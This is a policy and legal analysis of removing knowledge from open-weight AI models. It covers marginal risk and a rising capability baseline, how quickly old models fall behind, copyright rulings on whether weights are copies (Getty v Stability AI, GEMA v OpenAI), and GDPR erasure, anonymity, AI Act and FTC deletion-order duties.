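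max(o, n) − o,

and the removal reduces what is available to the person by

max(o, n) − max(o, f).

Since max(*o*, *f*) is never smaller than *o*, removal can prevent at most the harm that the release would have added.

Suppose, with invented scores, that the best public model scores 60 and the new one 63. The marginal risk is 3 points. Removing knowledge until the new model scores 20 prevents only those 3 points, because anyone seeking the knowledge can still use the model that scores 60, and even a perfect removal would prevent no more. A developer who defends a release by arguing that its marginal risk is tiny is therefore also giving a reason not to spend money on removal.

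*o* depends on what the developer removes. General biology is in every large model trained on ordinary scientific text, so someone who wanted it would lose little if all copies of gpt-oss disappeared. But a patient's record from one company's fine-tuning data may be in no other model. In that case *o* is close to zero before the release, and removing the record by then prevents the whole leak. OpenAI's comparison covers abilities that many models share, so a developer can't use it to judge whether it is safe to leave private records in.

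### How the baseline rises

If every developer measures its release against models that are already public, the total risk can grow substantially without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the best public model again scores 60, and five developers in turn publish models that score 63, 66, 69, 72 and 75. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only 3 points, but together they have added 15, and none of them had to argue that a public model scoring 75 was acceptable.

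If only one of the five developers filters its model, the benefit is temporary. If the third developer does so, the person stays at 66 instead of reaching 69, but moves to 72 when the fourth model appears. If all five filter, the person stays at 60. Each developer has little reason to act alone, although acting together would achieve five times as much.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to high or critical levels without any single large jump. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review how much the small increases add up to. But one company's restraint doesn't stop the baseline from rising. *Beyond the Binary* points out that another company can freely publish a model that the first considers too dangerous, with minimal evaluation.

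Rules that compare a release with the best closed models have a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues propose standardised evaluation for open models that match the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. OpenAI's o3 was at the frontier in April 2025. A year later, it was 12 points behind OpenAI's newest model on an index compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An open model with o3's abilities could qualify for lighter treatment in 2026 than in 2025, though it would be no less dangerous. Tse and colleagues also set red lines that do not depend on what other companies have released, which limits the problem.

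OpenAI's "High" level is another fixed limit. Such limits work best if all developers observe them. Once another developer's model has crossed the limit, holding back one more model denies little to an attacker, while ordinary users and people who defend computer systems lose a useful tool.

Filtering by a single developer achieves the most when that developer's model is ahead of all other open models, because releasing it unfiltered would add the most to what is already public. The benefit lasts until another developer releases an unfiltered model that is as capable. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. If a company published the weights of a leading closed model, filtering would therefore keep the removed ability from the public for perhaps four months.

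The lag is longer in computer security. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the strongest open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, report that the company first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last. This gave defenders some time with the model before attackers could download it, but once the weights were public, GLM-5.3 became part of the baseline for everyone else's releases.

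### How far an old model falls behind

A model's original weights do not change after publication, while newer models improve. Epoch AI measures this improvement with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap between the best open and closed models in 2026 is 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table gives scores for six models.

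| Model | Release | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | April 2024 | open | 122.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | open | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | open | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | open | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | closed | 159.4 |

Two open models released before gpt-oss score higher than it does. That fits OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not advance the frontier much, although the margins of error overlap and the index measures general ability, not biology.

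By April 2026, two years after its release, Llama 3-70B trailed Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, by 29 points and GPT-5.5 Pro by 37. The gap to Kimi K2.6 is about three and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The general trend supports a similar conclusion. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 28 points in two years. At that rate, an original model that started 8 points behind the best closed model would be 36 points behind the best closed model after two years. If the best open model were still 8 points behind the best closed one, the original would be 28 points behind the best open model.

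The owner of an old model can fine-tune it and give it better tools, but the security results for gpt-oss suggest that this won't close the gap with newer models. OpenAI used its most effective training methods and still could not fix the model's general failings. An older model that had received less training might gain more, but its owner would have little reason to make the effort except to get something newer models lack. People with modest computers don't necessarily need an old model either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

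As the original weights become outdated, removal becomes more useful only if newer models lack the knowledge the developer removed. Otherwise people will switch from the original to a better model that also has the dangerous knowledge.

### What stays useful in an old model

An older model can supply facts that a newer one lacks. How much this weakens the effect of removing those facts depends on whether their value lies in the information itself or in what a model can do with it.

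Older open models fall behind fastest on tasks that require planning and sustained work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were already public, but an attacker needed a model able to exploit them. A model from 2024 would probably be little help, however much it knew about computer security. The result also shows how quickly the 2025 tests of gpt-oss became outdated as a guide to what open models can do.

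Facts about security can go out of date too. Information about a flaw in a program is useful to an attacker only while people still run the flawed version. Facts about chemistry and biology don't expire, so an old model that reproduces them correctly is as good a source as ever.

Wallace and colleagues observe that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world rather than from reasoning. Old weights may therefore keep more of their value in biology than in computer security. But most of the improvement in their biology model came from ending its refusals and giving it a web browser. If a newer model can look up a published fact, its user doesn't need an old model that remembers it. Even with the browser and extra training, gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Someone with an old model would have the facts but even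 less help with that kind of work.

The original weights remain most useful for facts that are hard to find elsewhere, which often include personal data. A home address may be wrong after a few years, but a date of birth or a past diagnosis stays true. An old model can reveal such facts if it has memorised them, even if it is not very capable.

The same holds for memorised texts. If a 2024 model can repeat a song lyric word for word, it can still do so in 2026, and a model that scores 30 points higher could not produce a better copy.

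## Getty Images v Stability AI and GEMA v OpenAI: whether the weights are themselves a copy

A copyright owner who sues an AI developer over a song lyric wants the company to stop using the lyric without permission and to pay for past use. The owner is not usually trying to keep the lyric secret, since it is already on many websites. A version of the model with the lyric removed might help the company stop the unauthorized use, even if every determined person still has the original weights.

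For published weights, liability depends mostly on whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. Copyright lets the owner control who copies a work and who distributes the copies. If the weights contain a copy, a developer who offers them for download is distributing that copy, even if nobody prompts the model to reproduce the work. If they don't, the developer may still have copied the work during training, and a user may copy it by prompting the model to reproduce it, but offering the weights for download does not distribute a copy.

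In November 2025 two courts reached opposite results within a week. The High Court in London found no copies of Getty Images' photographs in Stable Diffusion, and the Regional Court in Munich found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### The claim over Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. As Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recounts in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped much of its case near the end of the trial. It gave up its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and its claim over the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said led to infringing images.

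Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company can be liable if it imports, sells or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. People in the UK could download Stable Diffusion's weights from Hugging Face, so Getty argued that Stability had imported and distributed infringing copies.

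Getty argued that Stability had to copy its pictures to make the weights, and that this alone made the weights an infringing copy. It did not claim that the weights contained the pictures. The claim covered several versions of Stable Diffusion, but Getty had dropped version 1.5 from its case, the one that stayed popular after Runway deleted it.

### "Article" and "infringing copy"

The judge held that an electronic copy in cloud storage can be an article and an infringing copy, rejecting Stability's argument that an article must be a physical object. She relied on the 1988 Act, which defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". At the time that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but English courts generally apply a statute to later technology unless its wording limits it to what existed when it was passed. If that part of the ruling stands, a developer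 can't escape liability merely because a download isn't a physical thing.

Getty lost on the second term. The judge held that using infringing copies to make something does not make the result an infringing copy, and that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, as the law firm Sidley (2025) reports. She discussed an earlier case, Sony v Ball (2004), in which a memory chip held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case decided that the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights had never held the pictures.

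The judge also distinguished downloading a model from using it remotely. A person in the UK who sends requests to a server abroad does not import the model, but a download could count as an import if the file were an infringing copy. Developers who publish weights therefore face more legal risk if courts treat weights as copies than developers who keep their models on foreign servers.

### Nine songs in Munich

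GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. OpenAI argued that the models held only statistical patterns and that users were responsible for what they asked for.

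The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that simple questions, such as requests for the lyrics or chorus of a named song, led ChatGPT to print large parts of the lyrics almost word for word. The output was too long and complex to be a coincidence, and a few invented lines at the beginning or end didn't make the songs any less recognisable. The court held that a text can be stored as numerical probabilities, just as it can in other technical forms. GEMA didn't have to identify which weights held which lines.

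The Munich court found copying both in the model and in its answers. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied this exception to copies made while assembling training data, but not to training the model itself.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, but rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by crediting them with altered lyrics, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports.

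The same chamber ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time over melodies and other musical elements in songs used by the music generator Suno. According to an account published by DATEV, a German software company, GEMA had typed in the original lyrics, a style and the title, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court found copying in the model, in its output and in the training Suno had carried out in the United States. The chamber has now applied its view to music as well as text, but no other court has yet confirmed it. In August, Groove's *Musik-KI-Anbieter Suno vor Gericht* (2026) reported that Suno could still appeal.

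### How far the courts disagree

The two cases came out differently largely because the evidence differed. Stability did not contest that 17 particular works belonging to Getty or its photographers were in the training data of three Stable Diffusion versions. The judge also had evidence that image generators can memorise individual pictures, mainly those that appear repeatedly in training. But Getty didn't allege that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its works, and nobody showed that it had. In Munich, the main evidence was model output.

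The London ruling therefore gives limited protection to the developer of an open-weight model that can recite a book. A claimant could argue that the file contains the work, which Getty did not argue. An English court might still decide that probabilities are not a copy, but the Getty case did not involve a model shown to recite a protected text.

The Munich ruling doesn't fit open-weight models any better, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are closed and the court did not have to decide whether offering a model for download distributes the lyrics in it. If the weights are a copy, a court could readily treat publishing them as distribution, but no court in these cases has yet done so.

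### Books in an open-weight model

Open-weight models can contain far more text than nine songs. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes tests on several models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers slid a short window along the text of each book to measure how much a model had memorised. They recovered large amounts from some books still in copyright, including works by J. K. Rowling, J. R. R. Tolkien and Albert Camus. For some books, the Llama 3 models had memorised about ten times as much as the researchers' initial worst-case estimates.

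A high score on this test does not mean that a person can get the whole book out of the model, because the tester supplies genuine text for every passage and the model never has to continue for long on its own. But the amount of memorisation led the researchers to give a model a single piece of real text and let it build on its own output, and they reconstructed one highly memorised book this way.

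This suggests that the legal question extends beyond closed chatbots and rare accidents. Llama 3.1 70B had millions of users in 2025, and everyone who downloaded it received whatever books its weights contain. A court might still care how much effort it takes to recover the text. The Munich judges relied on simple questions that anyone might ask, while reconstructing the book required a passage of the real text and a program to run the model repeatedly. But their later Suno ruling suggests that they don't require very simple prompts, since GEMA had supplied complete lyrics to recover the music.

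The memorisation was also uneven, so a developer could test for the most heavily memorised books and remove only those. This is a much smaller job than removing every copyrighted work from the training data.

### The appeals, and a case at the EU court

Neither judgment was final in December 2026. Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. The judge granting it wrote that the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The law firm Mills & Reeve expected two questions on appeal: whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained none. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026, but no decision appears to have followed by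 December.

OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, which does not appear to have ruled either. The company says the lower court misunderstood how its models work, because they store no copies of training data that anyone could simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the Munich court could have asked the EU Court of Justice whether memorisation counts as copying under EU law but saw no need to. A Hungarian court had already asked the EU court, among other things, whether training a language model amounts to reproduction. That case, Like Company v Google, is a dispute over news articles and Google's Gemini chatbot.

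Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended leaving the training questions unanswered because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he thinks the mining exception covers training in principle if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. That view is more favourable to developers than the Munich ruling, but it doesn't settle whether a memorised text in a finished model is a copy.

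The opinion does not bind the court, but the court usually follows its advisers and will rule in the coming months, according to *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026). If the court follows Szpunar, it will decide when a chatbot may reuse articles it has looked up online, without settling whether a model's weights are themselves a copy.

### A cleaned version if the weights are a copy

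No court in these cases has considered a developer who published a model, found a memorised work in it and then released a cleaned version. The consequences for such a developer, whether or not the weights count as a copy, must therefore be inferred from the existing rulings.

If the Munich view prevails, every new download may create another copy of the work, supplied by the developer. Replacing the file with a version that no longer contains the work would stop the developer from supplying more copies. The reasoning in Sony v Ball supports this, because a storage medium that no longer holds the work is no longer an infringing copy. Filtering a chatbot's answers would not be enough on this view, since the copy would remain in the weights. A developer who publishes weights also cannot control the filters on other people's machines.

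Removal can't undo earlier distribution. Suppose the developer's page had 100,000 downloads a month for ten months before the owner complained. If the developer replaces the file a month later, it will have supplied 1.1 million downloads of the original, compared with 2.2 million if it waits a year. Acting quickly halves the total, but one million of those downloads came before the complaint. These rulings leave open whether damages would rise in proportion to downloads.

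Other people who held copies of the weights would be answerable to the copyright owner for those copies. After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, most known downloads came from a community account. If those weights had contained a protected picture, whoever ran that account would have been supplying it instead of Runway. The model's licence would probably not protect that person, since a developer can't grant rights in someone else's photograph.

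For businesses in the UK, a developer's public notice that its original model contains a memorised novel could matter more than the edited file. Secondary infringement covers possession in the course of business, but only if the company knew or had reason to believe that it had an infringing copy, and the notice might give it that reason. Kim's study of retired models suggests that programmers rarely replace a model that still works, but a company's lawyers might insist on it. A hobbyist running the old weights at home would feel much less pressure to replace them.

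### Suppressed text

The Munich view also leaves unclear how thorough the removal has to be. An unlearned model may no longer recite a lyric on request, yet recite it again after a little further training. The copyright owner could compare the model to a compressed file, which still contains a text that nobody can read until they unpack it. The developer could reply that the Munich court relied on the lyrics the model produced in response to simple questions, which the unlearned model no longer produces.

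A court's expert could adapt the test that Siddiqui and colleagues used on image classifiers by training the cleaned weights further on text that does not include the lyric. If the lyric returns, the cleaned weights must still have held much of it. If it returns only after training on the lyric itself, the person who did that training may have put it there.

In one respect, a developer needs to remove less for copyright than for dangerous knowledge, because copyright protects the wording of a work and not the facts in it. Cheng and Amiri found that language models put through unlearning lost the ability to repeat a text before they lost the information in it. That would be a failure if the information were dangerous, but it may be what the developer wants for a news article, since a model that retains the facts is still useful.

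### A cleaned version if the weights are not a copy

If weights are never a copy, publishing the original weights was not an infringement on that ground, and the developer does not need to replace them. Removing knowledge would then matter mainly for what the model produces. A company that runs its own service can block prompts or filter answers, which is cheaper than changing the weights. In the Getty case, blocking prompts was enough for Getty to drop its claim over outputs. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* expresses doubt that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory for Getty, so other copyright owners may ask for more.

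The developer of an open-weight model can't block prompts on other people's computers. If a court held the developer responsible for what users produce there, removing the work from the weights would be the closest substitute. Szpunar's opinion offers some support for this argument, although it concerns a chatbot that looks up articles online. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he would hold a provider responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it fails to take suitable measures against it. Removing an article from the weights would not stop such a chatbot from finding the article on the web and repeating it.

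### If the way the weights were made is enough

Getty's argument, now on appeal, would be much worse for developers who rely on unlearning. If weights are an infringing copy because making them involved copying protected works, it makes no difference whether the finished model can reproduce any of those works. An unlearned version starts from the same weights and gets most of its abilities from the same training, so a court that accepted Getty's argument might well treat it as an infringing copy too. Many unlearning methods also train on the forget set, which means copying the works again to remove them.

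A model retrained from scratch without the works would avoid this problem. Unlearning and retraining could therefore have different legal effects even if the resulting models behaved identically. Few developers would retrain a large model to remove 17 photographs, but they might leave the works out of the training data for their next base model.

### What a cleaned version could show a court

Promptly replacing the weights would show that the developer took a complaint seriously, which might help against an accusation of deliberate infringement. It would also limit the period for which the copyright owner could claim damages for new downloads from the developer's page. It is uncertain how much this would reduce an award, because none of these rulings dealt with removal from published weights.

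Removing knowledge from the weights could also be a way of obeying a court order. The Munich order covers the lyrics of nine songs, not the whole model, but a developer can't delete lyrics from a file of weights the way it could delete files from a folder. If a court made the same order against an open-weight developer in Germany, the developer would have to change the weights or stop storing and distributing them there. It would also have to deal with any archived checkpoints on German servers, which would still contain the lyrics. An order against the developer alone would not remove copies other people had already downloaded.

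Removing a song from the model would not be a defence to copying it during training. The Suno ruling treats that copying as a separate infringement, which has already happened by the time anyone removes the song.

Publishing the edited weights may even help the copyright owner's case. An owner with both the original and edited weights could compare the two models' confidence on the text of a particular book, as Du and colleagues did with deleted texts, to gather evidence that the developer had trained on it. That evidence would be useful against a developer that disputes having trained on the work, which OpenAI and Suno did not do for the songs at issue in their cases.

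## European data-protection law: what erasure requires once copies are public

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, lets people require a company to erase data about them, which could include a home address that a model has memorised. If the company has already passed the data on, it must also tell the recipients about the erasure, but it doesn't have to get their copies back.

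### The right to erasure and the duty to pass it on

Article 17 of the GDPR requires the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The grounds reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 17 GDPR* include that the controller no longer needs the data, that the person the data is about has withdrawn the consent on which the processing relied, and that this person objects and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. Unlawful processing is another ground.

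*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists several exceptions to the right, including freedom of expression and information. A politician's request to remove a widely reported scandal from a model may therefore fail, while a private person's request to remove a leaked address may succeed.

Article 17(2) of the GDPR, as reproduced in Algolia's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, requires a controller that has made personal data public to take "reasonable steps, including technical measures" to tell other controllers processing the data that the person wants them to erase any links to it and any copies. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The rule is meant to strengthen the right to be forgotten online, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 66 UK GDPR*. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Right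 to erasure and right to restriction of processing*, calls the duty potentially wide-reaching and extremely difficult.

Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell each person or organisation to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person whose data was erased asks who these recipients are, the controller must tell her. The British version of the regulation, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 19*, has the same duty and exception.

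Under both articles, the developer's duty is to inform others. A company that receives the notice may have its own duty to erase the data, and the person can also send that company an erasure request herself.

### Old weights on other people's machines

Suppose an open-weight model prints a woman's address when someone types her name, and she has a valid claim to erasure. The developer can delete the address from its training data, delete or clean its saved checkpoints, and take the original weights off its download page. The developer has probably made the address public in the sense of Article 17(2) by publishing weights that reveal it, though this is an inference from the wording.

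The developer could then put a notice on the download page and write to the accounts that host copies or derived versions. It could also replace the files at the model's old download address with the cleaned ones. These steps take little effort once a cleaned version exists. The developer can write to everyone who has downloaded the model only if it collected their contact details. If it has only a download count, it can probably rely on the exception in Article 19, and the woman will not get a list of recipients either.

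A few messages might still reach most of the later users. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 had contained her address, the most useful message would have been to the account hosting the main community copy. A message to the owner of a rarely downloaded copy would have achieved far less, unless a stalker was using that copy.

If a public notice names the woman, strangers will know what to look for in a file they can still download. The developer would do better to announce only that the old version contains personal data, and to give the details privately to companies that need them. But someone who has built a model on the old weights can't check it for the woman's address without knowing who she is.

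These duties also apply only to controllers. A person who runs the old weights at home for private purposes may fall outside the GDPR, and a stalker is unlikely to delete a file because he receives a notice.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so if nobody can obtain personal data from a model, its developer has nothing to erase from the weights. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) explains how to judge whether a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, issued it at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion is guidance for those authorities, who decide each case on its facts.

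According to the Board, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in a form that people can still extract, so a model is not always anonymous just because its weights are numbers. Models designed to provide personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, can never be anonymous.

For other models trained on personal data, the Board sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting someone's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data was used in training, so a model that has memorised one patient's diagnosis fails even if it reveals nothing about a million others.

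Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists five kinds of evidence:

- the characteristics of the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual the individual records are;
- the context in which the developer releases the model;
- any additional information that a person may have and that would help identify someone;
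- the cost and time needed to get such information;
- the available technology and how it is developing.

Anonymity is harder to show for an open-weight model. The European Data Protection Board contrasts a model that only employees can use with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, and accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for the two. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks included in it. Filters on a model's answers may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but they may do nothing against someone who examines the weights directly. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to deal with the personal data in them.

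The developer also has to document its case. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has shown a leak.

The test for anonymity takes account of new technology, so a model may stop counting as anonymous when someone invents a better attack. Original weights that are already public remain exposed to every such attack.

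### Whether a cleaned version is anonymous beside its original

The Board doesn't discuss a developer who has published both an original model and a cleaned version, so the arguments below are inferences from its general test, not rulings by an authority.

The case against treating the cleaned model as anonymous rests on the additional information an attacker may have. Anyone can download the original, and comparing the two versions can recover records that the original alone does not reveal, as it did in the experiment with invented patient records. A developer who tested only the cleaned version would have missed this obvious attack. The extra recovery in that experiment is also hard to call insignificant.

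However, the patient's data is in the original model, not the cleaned one. A model retrained without her record could have existed if she had never visited the clinic. Treating it as personal data because comparing it with the original can expose her would have odd consequences. Another company's model that never contained her record might also count as data about her if it was similar enough to the original to help with the comparison. And as long as one copy of the original survived, a developer who had removed her record perfectly might still be unable to make the new model anonymous.

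The argument for anonymity seems stronger when the developer has fully retrained the model and changed much else than when a light edit has removed only one person's data. With more changes, comparing the new model with the original reveals less about any one person. Many unlearned models may fail the anonymity test even without that comparison, since further training can bring back what the developer meant to remove.

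If the cleaned version isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to publishing it. Publication can still be lawful, but the developer needs a legal basis for processing whatever personal data remains in the model.

### Models developed unlawfully

A developer may also have broken the law by training on personal data. The EDPB considers three situations, which differ in who uses the finished model and whether it still contains personal data.

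| Who uses the model | Personal data in the model | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Still there | Authorities decide case by case whether later use is lawful. An order to delete the data also prevents the developer from using it later. |
| Another organisation | Still there | Authorities examine both organisations, including whether the user properly checked how the developer had made the model. |
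| Either | Gone, because the developer anonymised the model before use | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, but authorities can still act over the training. |

Companies that download open weights and build products on them are in the position of the other organisation. The Board expects them to consider where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough they must be depends on the risk to the people whose data is in the model. A company that kept using the original weights after a public finding against the developer could hardly claim it didn't know about the infringement.

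If the weights of a cleaned version are anonymous, such a company can switch to that version without taking on the legal problems of the original training.

The third situation doesn't quite fit a model that the developer cleans after publication. The Board assumes that anonymisation comes before anyone uses the model, but people have already been using the original weights. Cleaning could therefore make later use of the new version lawful without changing how the law treats earlier use of the old one.

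Authorities can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing or order the developer to erase part of a dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. They may consider the risk to individuals, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The Board adds that they may also consider what the developer can do to remedy the infringement, such as retraining the model. A developer who already has a convincing cleaned version can therefore argue more strongly against losing the whole model.

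### The Commission's rule for older models

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, those providers need not retrain their models or apply unlearning where this is impossible for past actions, where some information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the training summary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text is more explicit about what is and isn't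 required for older models.

This concession is limited. A provider who could easily remove something can't use difficulty as an excuse, though the paragraph doesn't specify when removal is compulsory. The paragraph also concerns duties under the AI Act, and the EDPB stresses that measures under the GDPR are separate, so a developer shouldn't read the guidelines as permission to refuse a valid erasure request.

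The position appears to have changed little in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the AI Omnibus, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still gives August 2027 as the deadline for older models. It is less certain whether the Commission revised its guidelines on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. On 1 May 2026, the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed only the text of 18 July 2025, so the July 2026 date may be an error for 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown mentions no change to the rule on retraining and unlearning.

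The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market. For an open-weight model, a recall could cover only the copies on the developer's official pages.

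### Deletion orders in the United States

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to delete data and also to destroy the models they made with it. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) recounts that earlier orders had let companies keep their algorithms. The order in the FTC's case against Google and YouTube over children's data was one example.

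The change came in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo-app company that had used customers' data to develop facial recognition. The FTC gave it 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with the data at issue. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar requirement on WW International, the weight-loss company, and its subsidiary Kurbo over personal information collected from children. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the company had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The firm considered the order new because the case, unlike Everalbum's, was not about the algorithms themselves.

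These orders are stricter than the GDPR in one respect. An unlearned model was still developed in part with the unlawful data, so unlearning would probably not satisfy the wording of the Everalbum order, however well it worked. A company that wanted a replacement would have to train one without the data. The EDPB, by contrast, accepts that a company may use a model trained unlawfully if nobody can obtain personal data from it any longer.

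But the orders bind only the companies they name. The FTC's *Everalbum order* names Everalbum, Inc., which also did business as Ever and Paravision, as the respondent. If Everalbum had published its weights, the order would have required it to delete its own copies but would not have bound people who had already downloaded them.

The FTC dealt with third parties more directly in its December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops. The FTC announced that Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement* adds that the company had to identify, inform and instruct the third parties who had received material.

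This resembles Article 19's duty to notify recipients, and has the same weakness when applied to open weights. Rite Aid could be expected to know its suppliers, whereas the developer of a public model usually doesn't know who downloaded it. The order also puts the duty on Rite Aid, so the FTC would probably need a separate case to penalise a supplier that ignored the instruction.

### What removal does for the developer and the person

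A developer in Europe can remove personal data from a model's weights as part of complying with an erasure request. If the removal is effective, the developer can keep distributing a useful model without the person's data. Deleting the model would also stop the developer from distributing the data, but then no one could get the model from the developer, and users might turn to a copy of the original, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Whatever it does with the weights, the developer still has to deal with the training data and notify others.

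Removal may also strengthen the developer's legal basis for training. Many developers can't ask everyone on the web for consent and may rely instead on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their interest in the processing against its effect on the people concerned. The EDPB lists measures that can shift this balance in the developer's favour. A developer can let people report that a model has repeated their data and how it happened, then use those reports to assess unlearning methods. It can also honour erasure requests when the law doesn't require it to, and use techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training. Measures that the law already requires don't count towards this shift, so a developer strengthens its case more by removing personal data before it receives a valid request than by doing only what the law requires.

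Releasing a cleaned version only partly protects the woman whose address was in the original weights. New users of that version may never see her address, and companies that receive the developer's notice may switch to it. If she learns who else is using the old weights, she can send each of them an erasure request, and a national authority can order a controller to erase her data even if she has not asked. But she has to find these users one at a time, some may be outside Europe, and others will never announce that they have the file.

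Being able to object before training would have protected her better. The EDPB suggests that developers leave a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights. For a closed model, this delay mainly saves the developer from having to remove data later, but with an open-weight model, the developer can erase her address from every copy of the weights only before publication.
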